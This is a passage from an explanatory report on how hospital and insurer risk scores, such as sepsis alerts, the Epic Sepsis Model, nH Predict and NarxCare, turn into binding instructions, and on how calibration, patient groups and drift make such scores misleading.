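An override rate covers only the patients who have alerts. In the earlier example of 1,000 patients, 140 of the 196 sepsis alerts were false and 14 septic patients had no alert. Suppose that staff dismiss every false alert, accept every true one, and never look for sepsis in anyone else. They follow the software for 860 of the 1,000 patients and miss all 14 septic patients it did not flag, even though their override rate of 71% makes them look very independent.

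Clinicians also follow alerts more often when they have nothing to check the advice against. A prescriber who knows that a patient has taken ibuprofen for years without trouble has a good reason to override a warning about it. With a new patient, the prescriber has only the genetic result and the alert's recommendation. This may be why prescribers at Sanford overrode three-quarters of the alerts in the first situation and almost none in the second.

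Prescribers at Sanford may have relied too heavily on some of the alerts they accepted. The alert's default option was to remove the drug. About 86% of the alerts concerned people with moderately slow metabolism, for whom guidelines generally recommend changing the dose, but prescribers changed the dose in only 2.6% of their responses. In 43%, they removed the drug without replacing it. They may have decided that the patient did not need a painkiller, or they may have accepted the default because it was easy. The researchers did not collect patient outcomes, so their study cannot show which choice was better.

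Doctors overrode most of the kidney and blood-pressure alerts, but in four cases a doctor apparently signed one of the ready-made drug orders by mistake. One patient found losartan, a blood-pressure drug, on a visit summary and wrote that they had never taken it. The doctor replied that there may have been a misunderstanding and cancelled the order. Four errors are few among 1,243 alerts, but Samal and colleagues found them only because the patients had noticed.

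A risk score displayed without an alert can influence clinicians even though they have nothing to accept or override. In the surgical prediction trial, anaesthetists who were shown a model's estimates of kidney injury this way moved their own predictions towards the model's. A plausible 20% risk is also harder to check, and so to reject, than a warning about a drug the patient took yesterday. A hospital that tracks only overrides would miss this influence, even if the same anaesthetists dismissed nearly every drug alert.

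## How hospitals and insurers turn advice into instruction

A doctor can usually dismiss a drug alert with a click, so disagreeing takes almost no effort. An institution can make disagreement much harder without changing the score or its accuracy. It can write the score into a protocol, let the software call for help directly, require permission to depart from the advice, or judge staff by how closely their decisions match a forecast. Even without these measures, a clinician may follow a score for fear of blame.

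### Thresholds written into protocols

A protocol specifies what staff must do at a given score. Under the NEWS charts, for example, a nurse must inform the medical team at a total of 5. Hospitals often write such rules themselves. Under Northern Light Health's *Possible Adult Sepsis Alerts* (2025), a nurse who receives a sepsis alert must notify the doctor or other clinician in charge and document the call. The alert appears when the record contains at least two signs of inflammation and one of organ dysfunction. A nurse who thinks the alert is wrong still has to make the call, so each false alert takes up a few minutes.

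Some protocols also require a test. AMA's *Taking action on sepsis with smarter screening, handoffs* describes such a protocol at a Henry Ford Health hospital in Michigan. When a patient screens positive, the nurse orders a blood test for lactate, a sign that tissues may be short of oxygen. If the result is above 2 millimoles per litre, the nurse calls the doctor. They must then meet at the bedside to discuss fluids, antibiotics and next steps, but the protocol does not specify the treatment.

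A protocol is more dangerous when it leads straight to treatment. Adam Hart, an emergency nurse in Nevada, told Scientific American for its article *AI enters the exam room* about an elderly woman who arrived with very low blood pressure and set off a sepsis flag. The charge nurse told Hart to start intravenous fluids, as the protocol required. Hart saw a dialysis catheter below the woman's collarbone and refused, because her failing kidneys could not clear the fluid and it might end up in her lungs. The charge nurse repeated the instruction. A doctor who overheard the argument ordered a drug to raise her blood pressure instead. The hospital would not discuss the case but told the magazine that AI "supports, not supersedes" its staff's judgement. Nobody can know whether the fluids would have harmed her, but Hart had to defy a superior during an emergency to disagree with the protocol.

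The best evidence that a threshold can help comes from *Effectiveness of an Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Intervention for Detecting Clinical Deterioration*, a 2024 study of four general medicine units at one academic hospital. The units used the Epic Deterioration Index, a score that comes with a widely used electronic record system. When a patient's score crossed the threshold, nurses and doctors received an alert and followed an agreed routine together. Patients just above the threshold are about as ill as those just below it, but only those above it trigger the routine, so a sudden difference in outcomes at the threshold is probably due to the routine. Escalations, which included calls to an emergency team, transfers to intensive care and cardiac arrests, were 10.4 percentage points less common just above the threshold than just below it.

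This design, called regression discontinuity, supports a causal conclusion better than a before-and-after comparison does. But it applies only to patients near the threshold, and it tests the alert and the routine together. The result may also be less favourable than it appears, because staff who have already discussed a patient may feel less need to call the emergency team, even if the patient is no safer.

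### When the score calls the team

At RWJBarnabas Health, a New Jersey hospital group, the same index directly alerts the rapid response team, critical care staff who go to patients deteriorating on ordinary wards. The software recalculates each patient's score, on a scale of 0 to 100, every 15 minutes. When the score reaches the highest-risk range, above about 60, the software messages team members on their phones. Nahass, Hanna and colleagues evaluated the arrangement in NEJM AI in 2026, and RWJBarnabas Health (2026) summarises their results.

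The group's own committee set these rules. Becker's Hospital Review's *RWJBarnabas sees 15% drop in mortality with Epic predictive tool* reports that the committee adjusted the alerts after finding them oversensitive, and sent them to the response team instead of the ward nurse or attending doctor to save work and prevent delay. The committee also made exceptions, which *RWJBarnabas Links Real-Time Epic EDI Alerts Directly to Rapid Response Teams* (Pennic, 2026) lists. The software sends no message about patients who already have intensive or comfort care, or who set off a rapid response or sepsis alert in the previous six hours. In all other cases, a ward nurse who thinks the score is wrong can't stop the message.

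| High-risk patients at 11 hospitals (RWJBarnabas Health) | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Hospital stays with a rapid response activation | 25.3% | 37.5% |
| Deaths in hospital | 23.1% | 18.6% |

Among the study's 23,132 patients, transfers to intensive care did not rise significantly. The odds of death were 18% lower after adjustment for differences in patients' risk. The unadjusted fall was 24%, so the adjustment removed about a quarter of the apparent improvement.

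The automatic call probably did not cause the remaining fall in deaths by itself. An 18% reduction in the odds would lower a death rate of 23.1% to about 19.8%, or by 3.3 percentage points, while activations rose by 12.2 points. If the additional activations caused that whole fall, they saved more than a quarter of the patients who received them, which would be remarkable for a bedside visit. Nahass and colleagues credit staff training, greater awareness and alerts in the record as well as the automatic messages. Other changes could have helped too. Andy Anderson, a co-author, said in *Using AI to find patients who are getting sicker quicker* (Southwick, 2026) that the group had standardised its response teams and made sure a full team was available day and night, which could save lives even without an alert. The group was also finishing its move to a new electronic record system at around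 the time it introduced the score.

Even after the change, 62.5% of high-risk stays had no recorded activation. Some of these fell under the exceptions, and in others the team presumably looked at the patient's record and decided not to respond. So automation moved the first decision from the ward to the response team, which still had some discretion.

Other hospitals have someone review the score before it reaches the team. UCHealth in Colorado sends sepsis alerts to a remote centre, where nurses can check the chart and look into the room by camera, according to The Colorado Sun. At Kaiser Permanente, remote nurses also screen the alerts from Advance Alert Monitor. The hospital's response team then does a structured assessment and decides with the patient's doctor what to do next, according to Medical Xpress (2020).

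Elven Mitchell, who serves on the response team at a Kaiser hospital in Modesto, told Scientific American that about half the alerts from the central monitoring team are false, but that policy requires bedside staff to evaluate every one. If Mitchell's estimate is right, these alerts are more accurate than those in the earlier sepsis example, where 71% were false. Mitchell's main complaint is that each required visit takes a nurse away from patients already known to be in danger. Kaiser replied that its tools support clinicians and that care teams make the decisions. The two accounts are consistent, because the policy requires the visit but leaves the treatment to the team.

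Requiring clinicians to respond to a risk score does not guarantee better outcomes. *Implementation of an AI-Based Clinical Decision Support System Predicting In-Hospital Cardiac Arrest* cites a Cochrane review that found no consistent benefit to patients from combining early warning scores with response teams.

### Permission to disagree

Many alerts require the clinician to give a reason for declining. This takes little effort, as the Alabama prescribers showed by choosing the same stock phrase for 43% of their overrides. Getting another person's approval takes much more.

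Melissa Beebe, a cancer nurse at UC Davis Medical Center in California, described such a requirement to the Wall Street Journal in 2023. Becker's Hospital Review's *Nurses vs. AI* summarises the account. An alert indicated that one of Beebe's patients had sepsis. Beebe was sure the alert was wrong and the algorithm had not accounted for the patient's leukaemia. But Beebe understood the hospital's rules to mean that a nurse needs a doctor's approval to depart from the sepsis protocol, and could face discipline if the decision turned out to be wrong. Beebe drew the patient's blood, although this exposed the patient to a risk of infection and extra cost, and the test was negative.

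UC Davis disputed this account. It told the newspaper that it recommends the protocol but does not require it, and that a nurse who disagrees should use clinical judgement and contact the doctor. It also said it does not discipline nurses for overriding an algorithm unless they do something "blatantly against standards of care". The two accounts are still similar, because in both a nurse who follows the alert can act alone, while one who disagrees has to contact a doctor. The exception for blatant errors also gives nurses little reassurance, since they cannot know in advance how a manager will classify a missed case of sepsis.

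Hospitals can instead let nurses disagree with an alert without calling anyone. At UC San Diego, the emergency nurse receives the sepsis alert and judges whether to pass it on to a doctor, according to *Does AI-Driven Tool Improve Evidence-Based Care and Reduce Sepsis Mortality?*

Surveys by National Nurses United, the largest American union of registered nurses, suggest that other nurses share Beebe's experience. Becker's Hospital Review describes one in which 24% of 1,042 nurses reported that AI had prompted them to make choices they believed were not in patients' best interest. Of these nurses, 17% could override the algorithm, 34% needed permission from a doctor or supervisor, and 31% could not override it at all. Fierce Healthcare's *National Nurses United pushes back against deployment of 'unproven' AI in healthcare* reports a later survey in which 40% of nurses at hospitals that use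 algorithms to predict patient outcomes could not override predictions they disagreed with.

These figures are weak evidence of how common the problem is. National Nurses United used its survey to call for an immediate pause on AI in health care, and nurses with complaints may have been more likely to respond. "Cannot override" is also ambiguous. The number is an instruction only if the nurse has to act on it, but a nurse who cannot change the number on the screen may still be free to treat the patient differently.

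A required signature can also fail in the opposite way, when the person signing hardly looks at the case. Potter (2026), in *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn’t New. Here’s Where It Actually Stands*, describes a lawsuit against the insurer Cigna alleging that a computer system let its doctors deny claims in batches, at about one a second. If this is true, a doctor formally made each decision without time to consider it.

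### Targets and the nH Predict case

A performance target allows any decision but counts each departure against the person or department that managers are measuring. US Medicare, for example, measures the share of sepsis patients who receive a set of tests and treatments on time. Mednition's *How Adventist Health Glendale Achieved 90% Sepsis Compliance with AI* reports that a California hospital raised its result from 54% to 90% with a nurse-led protocol and Mednition's own software. This is a vendor's account of a success, and compliance is only an indirect sign of better care. A doctor who rightly withholds fluids from a patient like Hart's could lower the hospital's figure.

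The most serious allegations about a target concern nH Predict, a tool from UnitedHealth Group's subsidiary naviHealth. It forecasts how many days of care a patient will need after leaving hospital, for example in a rehabilitation facility, by comparing the patient with about six million others. UnitedHealth sells Medicare Advantage plans, which are private plans that provide Medicare benefits mainly to older Americans, and in which the insurer decides how much of this care to cover.

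Gene Lokken, a 91-year-old Wisconsin man, fractured a leg and ankle in 2022. According to a lawsuit by his estate, UnitedHealth covered about 19 days of rehabilitation, then stopped because of an algorithm called nH Predict, and his family paid for nearly a year of care until he died. In the suit, which is in a federal court in Minnesota, the estate and other patients or their families allege that the company denied care by using nH Predict in place of the judgement of patients' doctors.

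InsuranceNewsNet's *Minnesota judge* recounts a report by the news organisation STAT that internal documents showed managers setting a goal for clinical employees to keep rehabilitation stays within 1% of the days the algorithm projected. Potter, a critic of the insurance industry, adds that staff who missed the goal risked discipline. For a single 20-day stay, 1% is less than five hours. Even if managers averaged the figure over many patients, an employee who allowed one patient five extra days would have to shorten other stays to compensate. Under such a target, the employee's formal freedom to disagree with each forecast would hardly matter.

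UnitedHealth has described the tool as only a guide. In its *Second Amended Answer to First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2026), UnitedHealth Group denies nearly every allegation. It admits that an affiliate insured Lokken, that appeals were submitted for him, and that it did not cover the services he received after the denial, but it does not admit that an algorithm made the decision.

The 90% error rate often attributed to nH Predict comes from the lawsuit, which alleges that about 90% of appealed denials were reversed and that only about 0.2% of patients appealed. On those numbers, 20 of every 10,000 patients would appeal and 18 would win. This does not support a 90% error rate overall, because the other 9,980 cases would remain unexamined and people with strong cases are probably more likely to appeal. Reversal rates are also high across Medicare Advantage insurers. Potter reports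 that in 2023 these insurers denied 3.2 million requests for care, patients appealed about 12% of the denials, and more than 80% of those appeals succeeded. The allegation does suggest, however, that many patients who could have won never appealed.

A US Senate report from October 2024 found that UnitedHealth's denial rate for care after a hospital stay had more than doubled, according to ArentFox Schiff's *Federal Court Orders Broad Discovery Against UHC in AI Coverage Denial Lawsuit*. This is consistent with the plaintiffs' account, but the company could have tightened its rules for other reasons, and a denial rate cannot show how staff used a forecast.

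The court has so far ruled on which claims can continue and what evidence the company must hand over. In February 2025, it dismissed several claims but allowed those for breach of contract and breach of the duty of good faith to proceed, Becker's reports in *Judge allows lawsuit over UnitedHealth Medicare Advantage AI denials to move forward*. The remaining claims rest on plan documents that state that clinicians make coverage decisions. The plaintiffs therefore need to show who or what made those decisions, and they could win even if the forecasts were accurate.

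On 9 March 2026, a magistrate judge ordered UnitedHealth to produce a wide range of documents. The Becker's article *Judge orders UnitedHealth to hand over documents in AI coverage denial case* reports that the judge granted at least part of six of the plaintiffs' seven categories of request. The judge refused to make UnitedHealth produce the tool's source code or all disciplinary records. Disciplinary records could be some of the best evidence of what happened to staff who disagreed with the tool, so the plaintiffs may need other evidence.

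On 1 September 2026, the judge allowed UnitedHealth to amend its answer and gave the plaintiffs until 14 October to name their experts (U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota, *Scheduling Order*, 2026). In its amended answer, UnitedHealth notes that the court has not certified a class, which it would have to do before the plaintiffs could represent other patients. Under the court's May order, the case should be ready for trial in about December 2027 (*Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order*, 2026), but the parties have since had to propose new dates. The court has not decided whether nH Predict determined anyone's coverage or whether managers punished staff for departing from it.

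### Fear of blame

NarxCare, made by the American company Bamboo Health, may influence treatment without any protocol or target. US states keep databases of prescriptions for controlled drugs such as opioids, and NarxCare converts a patient's entries into scores from 000 to 999 for narcotics, sedatives and stimulants. It also gives an overdose risk score on the same scale. The company advises doctors not to base a decision on a score alone.

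A doctor may still be afraid to ignore a high score, because law enforcement agencies use the same databases to look for doctors who prescribe too much. In *Dosing Discrimination*, Oliva (2022) argues that this gives doctors a reason to avoid patients whom the software rates as risky. A doctor who prescribes to such a patient may later have to explain the decision to an investigator, but is unlikely to be questioned for refusing, even though the patient bears most of the harm from an unnecessary refusal.

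Szalavitz (2021), in *The Pain Was Unbearable. So Why Did Doctors Turn Her Away?*, describes a woman with endometriosis, a painful disease, whose gynaecologist cited a NarxCare report when ending her care. She came to suspect that the database had counted drugs prescribed for her dogs. Her case makes it plausible that doctors turn patients away because of a score, but it can't show how often they do. A fall in opioid prescriptions after a state adopts NarxCare wouldn't show this either, because guidelines and prosecutions have also pushed doctors to prescribe less.

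Fear of malpractice suits could have a similar effect. In *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*, Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2021) gave 2,000 American adults, as potential jurors, a scenario in which a doctor accepted or rejected an AI's treatment advice and the patient came to harm. When the AI had recommended standard care, participants judged doctors who accepted the advice more favourably than those who rejected it. Doctors who rejected a recommendation for unusual care and gave standard care instead got no similar protection.

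In *Randomized Study of the Impact of AI on Perceived Legal Liability for Radiologists* (2025), Bernstein, Sheppard and colleagues asked 1,334 adults about a radiologist who had missed a brain bleed or a lung cancer.

| Participants who sided with the patient (Bernstein and colleagues) | Brain bleed | Lung cancer |
|---|---|---|
| Radiologist used no AI | 56.3% | 65.2% |
| AI also missed the abnormality | 50.0% | 63.5% |
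| AI found the abnormality | 72.9% | 78.7% |

Participants judged the radiologist considerably more harshly when the AI had been right, but the radiologist got no clear protection when the AI had made the same mistake. In the brain case, participants were more lenient when they learned how often the AI raised false alarms. A juror who sees only the one alert that proved correct may not realise how many similar alerts a sensible doctor had to dismiss.

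Both experiments are about diagnosis or treatment advice, and a 15% risk of deterioration is harder to present in court as a warning that a doctor ignored. The participants answered alone, whereas real jurors would hear opposing experts and deliberate. The studies measured jurors' opinions, so they do not show that doctors change their decisions in response. If doctors did respond, they would probably act on more alerts than their own judgement supports. In the earlier sepsis example, a doctor who wanted no unanswered alerts on record would have to act on all 196, including 140 false ones.

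### The case for binding protocols

There are good reasons to limit clinicians' discretion, since clinicians are less consistent than a rule and patients can suffer as a result. In the TREWS study, clinicians dismissed correct sepsis alerts more often in the evening and at night. A protocol applies equally at all hours, and it prompts action for a patient whom busy staff have neglected.

Although a binding rule takes discretion from one person, it can also save time, protect junior staff and give someone else the authority to act. The Henry Ford nurse can order a lactate test without waiting for a doctor, and the RWJBarnabas team hears about a patient even if a nurse is reluctant to disturb senior colleagues.

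New York began requiring hospitals to follow sepsis protocols in 2013, after a 12-year-old boy died of sepsis that doctors had missed. *Association Between State-Mandated Protocolized Sepsis Care and In-hospital Mortality Among Adults With Sepsis* (Kahn, Davis and colleagues, 2019) compared New York with four states that had no such requirement. By the end of the study, the death rate among New York's sepsis patients was 3.2 percentage points lower than the trend in those states predicted. The comparison was not randomized, and the protocols did not depend on machine-learned scores, but the result is still a serious problem for the view that more discretion is always safer.

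Whether a rule should be binding depends mainly on what it makes clinicians do. If clinicians had been required to respond to the TREWS alerts they dismissed, they would have responded unnecessarily about seven times for each additional septic patient. By the trade-offs in the earlier sepsis example, that is acceptable for a bedside examination but not for a risky treatment. A compulsory examination would have brought Hart to the woman's bedside, where he saw the catheter, but compulsory fluids would have kept him from acting on what he saw.

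## Scores that are wrong for some hospitals, patients and years

A rule that requires staff to act at a set score is reliable only if that score means the same risk for every patient, in every hospital and in every year. Often it doesn't, so staff can follow the rule exactly and still treat the wrong people.

### How a calibration error becomes a treatment error

Statisticians often summarize a model's calibration as a straight line. Probabilities stop at 0 and 100%, so they first convert each probability *p* to its logit, the natural logarithm of *p*/(1 − *p*), which has no such limits. The line is then:

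logit(observed risk) = *a* + *b* × logit(predicted risk)

In a well-calibrated model, *a* is 0 and *b* is 1. *Calibration* (Van Calster, McLernon and colleagues, 2019) explains how to read other values. A negative *a* means that the predictions are too high overall, and a positive *a* means that they are too low. If *b* is below 1, the predictions are too extreme, meaning too high for high-risk patients and too low for low-risk patients. A common cause is overfitting, where developers fit a model so closely to their own data that it reproduces chance patterns.

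Suppose *a* is 0 and *b* is 0.57, which was the slope of the Utrecht nausea model before Kappen and colleagues updated it. A predicted risk of 80% has a logit of 1.39. Multiplying by 0.57 gives 0.79, which converts back to a risk of 69%. A predicted risk of 10% has a logit of −2.20, which becomes −1.25, or a risk of 22%.

| Predicted risk | Observed risk if *a* = 0 and *b* = 0.57 |
|---|---|
| 2% | 10% |
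| 10% | 22% |
| 20% | 31% |
| 50% | 50% |
| 80% | 69% |

The same model causes undertreatment at a low treatment threshold and overtreatment at a high one. If doctors treat at a risk of 20%, they will leave out every patient with a predicted risk between 8% and 20%, although these patients' real risk is above 20%. If they treat only at 70%, they will wrongly include patients with predictions between 70% and 82%. Calibration errors matter most for risks close to the threshold, as *A framework for quantifying net benefits of alternative prognostic models* points out. A patient with a predicted risk of 2% has a real risk of 10%, but doctors would correctly give no treatment at either threshold.

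Using a score that overestimates risk can be worse than treating nobody. A doctor who treats at 20% accepts four unnecessary treatments for each useful one. If only 15 of every 100 patients above the threshold have the outcome, the net benefit is 15 − 85/4, or about minus 6, so the doctor would do better to treat nobody. *Why decision curves cross treat-all and treat-none* gives the general rule that net benefit is negative whenever the observed risk among the selected patients is below the threshold. Underestimation can make using the score worse than treating everyone.

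It is hard to predict whether a model will overestimate or underestimate risk in a new hospital. Van Calster and colleagues describe a model for blocked coronary arteries that researchers developed at 18 centres, where 31% of patients had the disease. The model overestimated risk in Innsbruck, even though more patients there (44%) had the disease. Its predictions were also too extreme (*b* was 0.63). Raising all the predictions to allow for Innsbruck's higher disease rate would have made the error worse.

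### When a new equation changes who qualifies

Replacing one risk equation with another can change who qualifies for treatment, even if the threshold stays the same. British doctors have used several equations to estimate a patient's ten-year risk of cardiovascular disease. Van Calster and colleagues compare two of them, NICE Framingham and QRISK2, using a validation study of 2 million British patients.

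| | NICE Framingham | QRISK2 (2011 version) |
|---|---|---|
| AUC | 0.776 | 0.771 |
| Calibration | Overestimated risk | Good |
| Men aged 35 to 74 with a predicted risk of 20% or more | 206 per 1,000 | 110 per 1,000 |

A practice that switched from NICE Framingham to QRISK2 would have 96 fewer men per 1,000 above the traditional 20% threshold, with no change in the men's health. NICE Framingham had a very slightly higher AUC, so anyone who chose between the equations on AUC would have picked it and classified almost twice as many men as high-risk as QRISK2 would.

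A preventive drug may also help someone whose risk is below 20%, so the extra men were not necessarily worse off. But if doctors think treatment should start at 20%, an equation that overestimates risk makes them treat people below that level without having decided to. When doctors switch to a better-calibrated equation, patients can lose their eligibility because of a statistical correction, without any new evidence about whether the treatment helps them.

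### The Epic Sepsis Model

Epic Systems supplies a sepsis score with its electronic record system, which 56% of American hospitals and health systems used in 2021. The company developed the first version with data collected from three health systems between 2013 and 2015. Researchers at the University of Michigan tested it on 38,455 hospitalizations at their own medical centre in 2018 and 2019. The university's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* puts the AUC at 0.63, compared with the 0.76 to 0.83 that Epic reported.

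Sepsis occurred in 2,552 of the hospitalizations. At a threshold of 6, the model flagged only 843 of these, a sensitivity of 33%. It flagged 6,971 hospitalizations in all, and about 12% of them involved sepsis. Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking Debate, Researchers Question Validity of Epic's Sepsis Prediction Model* reports that clinicians who re-examined a patient every time the score passed 6 would have to do 109 evaluations to find one patient who developed sepsis within four hours. Of the 1,709 septic patients the model missed, 60% still received timely antibiotics.

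The most useful alerts are for septic patients whom clinicians would otherwise treat late. The model flagged 183 patients with sepsis who had not received timely antibiotics, or one for every 38 hospitalizations it flagged. Jercich reports in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power* that Epic cited the same 183 as patients who might have been missed without the model. Finding one such patient may justify briefly examining 38 patients, but not giving all 38 a course of antibiotics.

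Epic also objected that the researchers had not tuned the model and had chosen a low threshold, suitable for a response team that wants to check many patients. The threshold they used, 6, was within Epic's recommended range of 5 to 8. A higher threshold would have reduced the false alerts but left the AUC at 0.63.

The dispute over how to define sepsis is more substantial. Epic had used billing codes to identify patients with sepsis and dated its onset to when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. Karandeep Singh, one of the Michigan researchers, said Epic had therefore trained the model to predict sepsis that clinicians had already recognized. His team used criteria closer to those of US health agencies and discarded scores from after the clinician had acted. Singh considered Epic's definition imprecise and of little clinical meaning, though he did not call the company's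 analysis wrong.

*Epic overhauls sepsis algorithm* (Becker's Hospital Review, 2022) reports Epic's reply that sepsis has no single accepted definition, and that the current consensus definition, Sepsis-3, did not exist when the company developed its first model. Sepsis-3 requires a suspected infection and organ dysfunction. Epic's point about timing is fair for a model trained on data from 2013 to 2015. But Epic released the model in 2018, two years after Sepsis-3 was published, so it could have tested the model against the new definition before selling it.

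A later Michigan study, *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment* (Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues, 2024), measured how much the timing matters. It used the highest score from each of 77,582 hospitalizations and repeated the calculation with progressively earlier cut-offs.

| Scores included (Kamran and colleagues) | AUC | Sensitivity | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|
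| All scores until discharge | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Only scores before the patient met the criteria for sepsis | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Only scores before the criteria and before any sign of treatment | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

In 85% of septic patients, clinicians had ordered a relevant test or treatment before the patient met the criteria for sepsis. The model used some of these orders, including those for antibiotics, to calculate the score. A high score could therefore mean that a doctor already suspected sepsis, in which case the score gave the doctor no new information.

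The AUC of 0.47, slightly worse than chance, probably understates the model's accuracy. Half of the septic patients met the criteria within five hours, and most showed signs of treatment even earlier, so the model had little time to give them a high score. Many patients without sepsis stayed for days, so their scores had more chances to rise. Even so, the 0.87 is clearly weak evidence that the model gives early warning.

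In Becker's Hospital Review's *Epic's AI sepsis model faces hurdles, study finds*, an Epic spokesperson responded to the 2024 study by saying that other researchers had linked the model to 44% lower odds of death from sepsis and to antibiotics about 40 minutes earlier. Such results are possible even when a score is inaccurate. The time saved was similar in the small American trial that combined a sepsis flag with a message to a pharmacist, and the pharmacist may have contributed more to it than the score did.

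The model's accuracy also varied between hospitals. *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors*, from the University of Michigan, describes a study of more than 800,000 patient encounters at nine hospitals between January 2020 and June 2022. The model did worse in hospitals with more sepsis, more patients with several health conditions and more cancer patients. The researchers suggest that sepsis is harder to distinguish when many other patients are also very ill. This makes sense, but nine hospitals are too few to separate the effects of the three factors, which tend to occur together.

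### How well the revised model works

Epic released a revised model in 2022. It uses a more flexible algorithm and the Sepsis-3 definition, and STAT's *Epic overhauls popular sepsis algorithm criticized for faulty alarms* reports that the company now advises hospitals to train it on their own data before using it. Wong, Currey and colleagues tested the model on 227,091 encounters at four health systems, all of which had trained it locally, in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (2026). To compare the systems, they found the score at which the model caught 60% of septic patients in each one.

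| Wong and colleagues | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encounters with sepsis, after exclusions | 4.1% | 6.4% | 3.5% | 1.8% |
| AUC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Score that catches 60% of septic patients | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Positive predictive value at that score | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |

The revised model did better than the original in all of these health systems. The original's AUC ranged from 0.65 to 0.84 across them, and its positive predictive value at the same sensitivity ranged from 7% to 14%. Michigan's low figure and Epic's higher ones may therefore both have been accurate for the original model in different hospitals.

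However, the same score still means different things at different hospitals. A threshold of 25, which Epic suggests for initial testing, would catch fewer than 60% of septic patients at Michigan and more than 60% at Emory. Sepsis was also much rarer at MetroHealth than in Oregon, so alerts at MetroHealth were correct less often, even though the AUC was higher there.

For some patients, the model gives no usable warning. Epic considers scores from the first hour unreliable if the patient has no blood count yet. At Michigan, 30% of septic patients met the sepsis criteria within that hour and had no blood count, so Wong and colleagues excluded them. The sensitivity of 60% applies only to the remaining patients.

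The revised model's measured performance also depends on the definition of sepsis. In *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026) tested a locally trained version at Mass General Brigham, a Massachusetts hospital group, without showing clinicians the scores. For the same 198,494 encounters, the AUC was 0.85, 0.89 or 0.94, depending on which of three standard definitions they used. They also warn that a score of 60 does not mean a 60% risk.

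The choice of patients matters even more. Two-thirds of the encounters at Mass General Brigham were emergency visits by people who went home, almost none of whom had sepsis. Including them makes it easy to rank patients by risk. Under Sepsis-3, the AUC was 0.89 for all patients but 0.75 for those admitted from the emergency department, who are the patients ward staff care for.

*Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (Tuttle, Maas and colleagues, 2026) tested the revised model without local training on 31,951 hospitalizations at Tufts Medicine, another Massachusetts group. In the usual analysis, which takes one high score per patient, the AUC was 0.86. The researchers then tested how well the score at each hour of the stay predicted sepsis in the next eight hours, which is closer to the question a clinician faces. The average AUC was 0.62,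 with about 24 false alerts for each true one.

Other researchers found higher figures for individual predictions. Dutta and colleagues report 0.84 for the same eight hours, and Wong and colleagues report 0.75 to 0.85 for twelve. Local training could explain some of the gap. The difference in method probably explains some too, because Tuttle and colleagues compared patients at the same point in their stay. Sepsis is most common in the first hours, so an analysis that mixes early and late scores can credit the model for high scores that merely reflect that timing.

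The evaluations also conflict on how to reduce the number of alerts. Wong and colleagues recommend silencing alerts for a period after the first, and found that silencing them for eight hours greatly reduced their number. When Tuttle and colleagues simulated the same rule, the average AUC fell to 0.53, barely better than chance. Patients who develop sepsis often have an early false alert, and silencing then suppresses the later, correct one. A hospital that silences alerts therefore has to test the model and the silencing rule together, because the model's accuracy alone will not show the effect.

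Many hospitals have not switched to the revised model. According to Epic figures cited by Wong and colleagues, 95 organizations with 731 hospitals used it in August 2025, while more than 100 organizations still used the original.

### Patient groups and the wrong outcome

A model that performs well on average can still perform poorly for particular groups of patients. At Tufts, a threshold of 25 produced very different errors in young and old patients.

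| Age group (Tuttle and colleagues) | Sepsis | Sensitivity | Specificity | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 34 | 0.7% | 35% | 99% | 0.87 |
| 34 to 69 | 2.7% | 59% | 91% | 0.86 |
| Over 69 | 7.0% | 67% | 68% | 0.75 |

The model missed about two-thirds of young patients with sepsis and raised false alerts for about a third of old patients without it. Its AUC was highest for the youngest of the three age groups, so a hospital that compared only AUCs would not notice how many young patients with sepsis the model missed.

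The best-known case of unfairness in a health algorithm is a commercial model that American health systems used to choose patients with complex needs for extra help. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) found that Black patients were considerably sicker than White patients with the same score. The model predicted how much a patient's care would cost, and the health systems treated this as a measure of how much help the patient needed. But they spent less on Black patients than on equally ill White patients, because Black patients had less access to care.

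Suppose two patients are equally ill, but one receives care costing $12,000 a year and the other, who struggles to get appointments, receives care costing $8,000. A programme that accepts patients with predicted costs of $10,000 or more will accept only the first, even if the model predicts both costs perfectly. More data or a better algorithm would not help the second patient. A calibration check that compared predicted costs with actual costs would not reveal the problem either.

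*Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* estimates that removing the bias would raise the share of Black patients among those qualifying for extra help from 17.7% to 46.5%. This estimate does not show how much the extra help would improve anyone's health.

Researchers now often check whether a model works equally well for different racial groups. All three 2026 evaluations of Epic's revised sepsis model report its accuracy by race. Wong and colleagues found no major differences beyond those expected from the groups' different sepsis rates. Among patients with sepsis at Tufts, the model identified 60% of Black patients and 63% of White patients.

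These results are reassuring about ranking, but such checks could miss the kind of error that Obermeyer and colleagues found. The Sepsis-3 definition in these studies counts patients as septic only if clinicians ordered a culture and antibiotics. If clinicians overlooked sepsis more often in one group, the records would count the missed patients as not having sepsis, and a model that gave them low scores would appear correct. These studies contain no evidence that this happened, but comparing accuracy between groups is a fair test only if the recorded outcome is equally accurate for each group.

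### Changes in patients, practice and recording

A score can also become less accurate without any change to its formula. The patients may change, for example when a hospital takes over smaller ones. Clinical practice may change, which alters either the outcome or the meaning of an input. Van Calster and colleagues note that European fertility clinics began to transfer fewer embryos at a time and freeze more for later, which can make an older model's predictions of a live birth wrong. Recording may also change, so that the same illness is entered under a different code.

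In *AI Gone Astray* (2022), Yang, Karstens and colleagues tried to separate these causes. The formulas of commercial sepsis models were not public, so the researchers built replicas from the published lists of inputs. One set used the types of data in Epic's first model, and another used only age and six vital signs, like a model from the company Dascena. They trained the replicas on intensive care patients at a Boston hospital from 2008 to 2010 and tested them on later patients.

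| Replica (AUC, from Yang and colleagues) | 2008–2010 | 2011–2013 | 2014–2016 | 2017–2019 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neural network, Epic's inputs | 0.729 | 0.723 | 0.578 | 0.525 |
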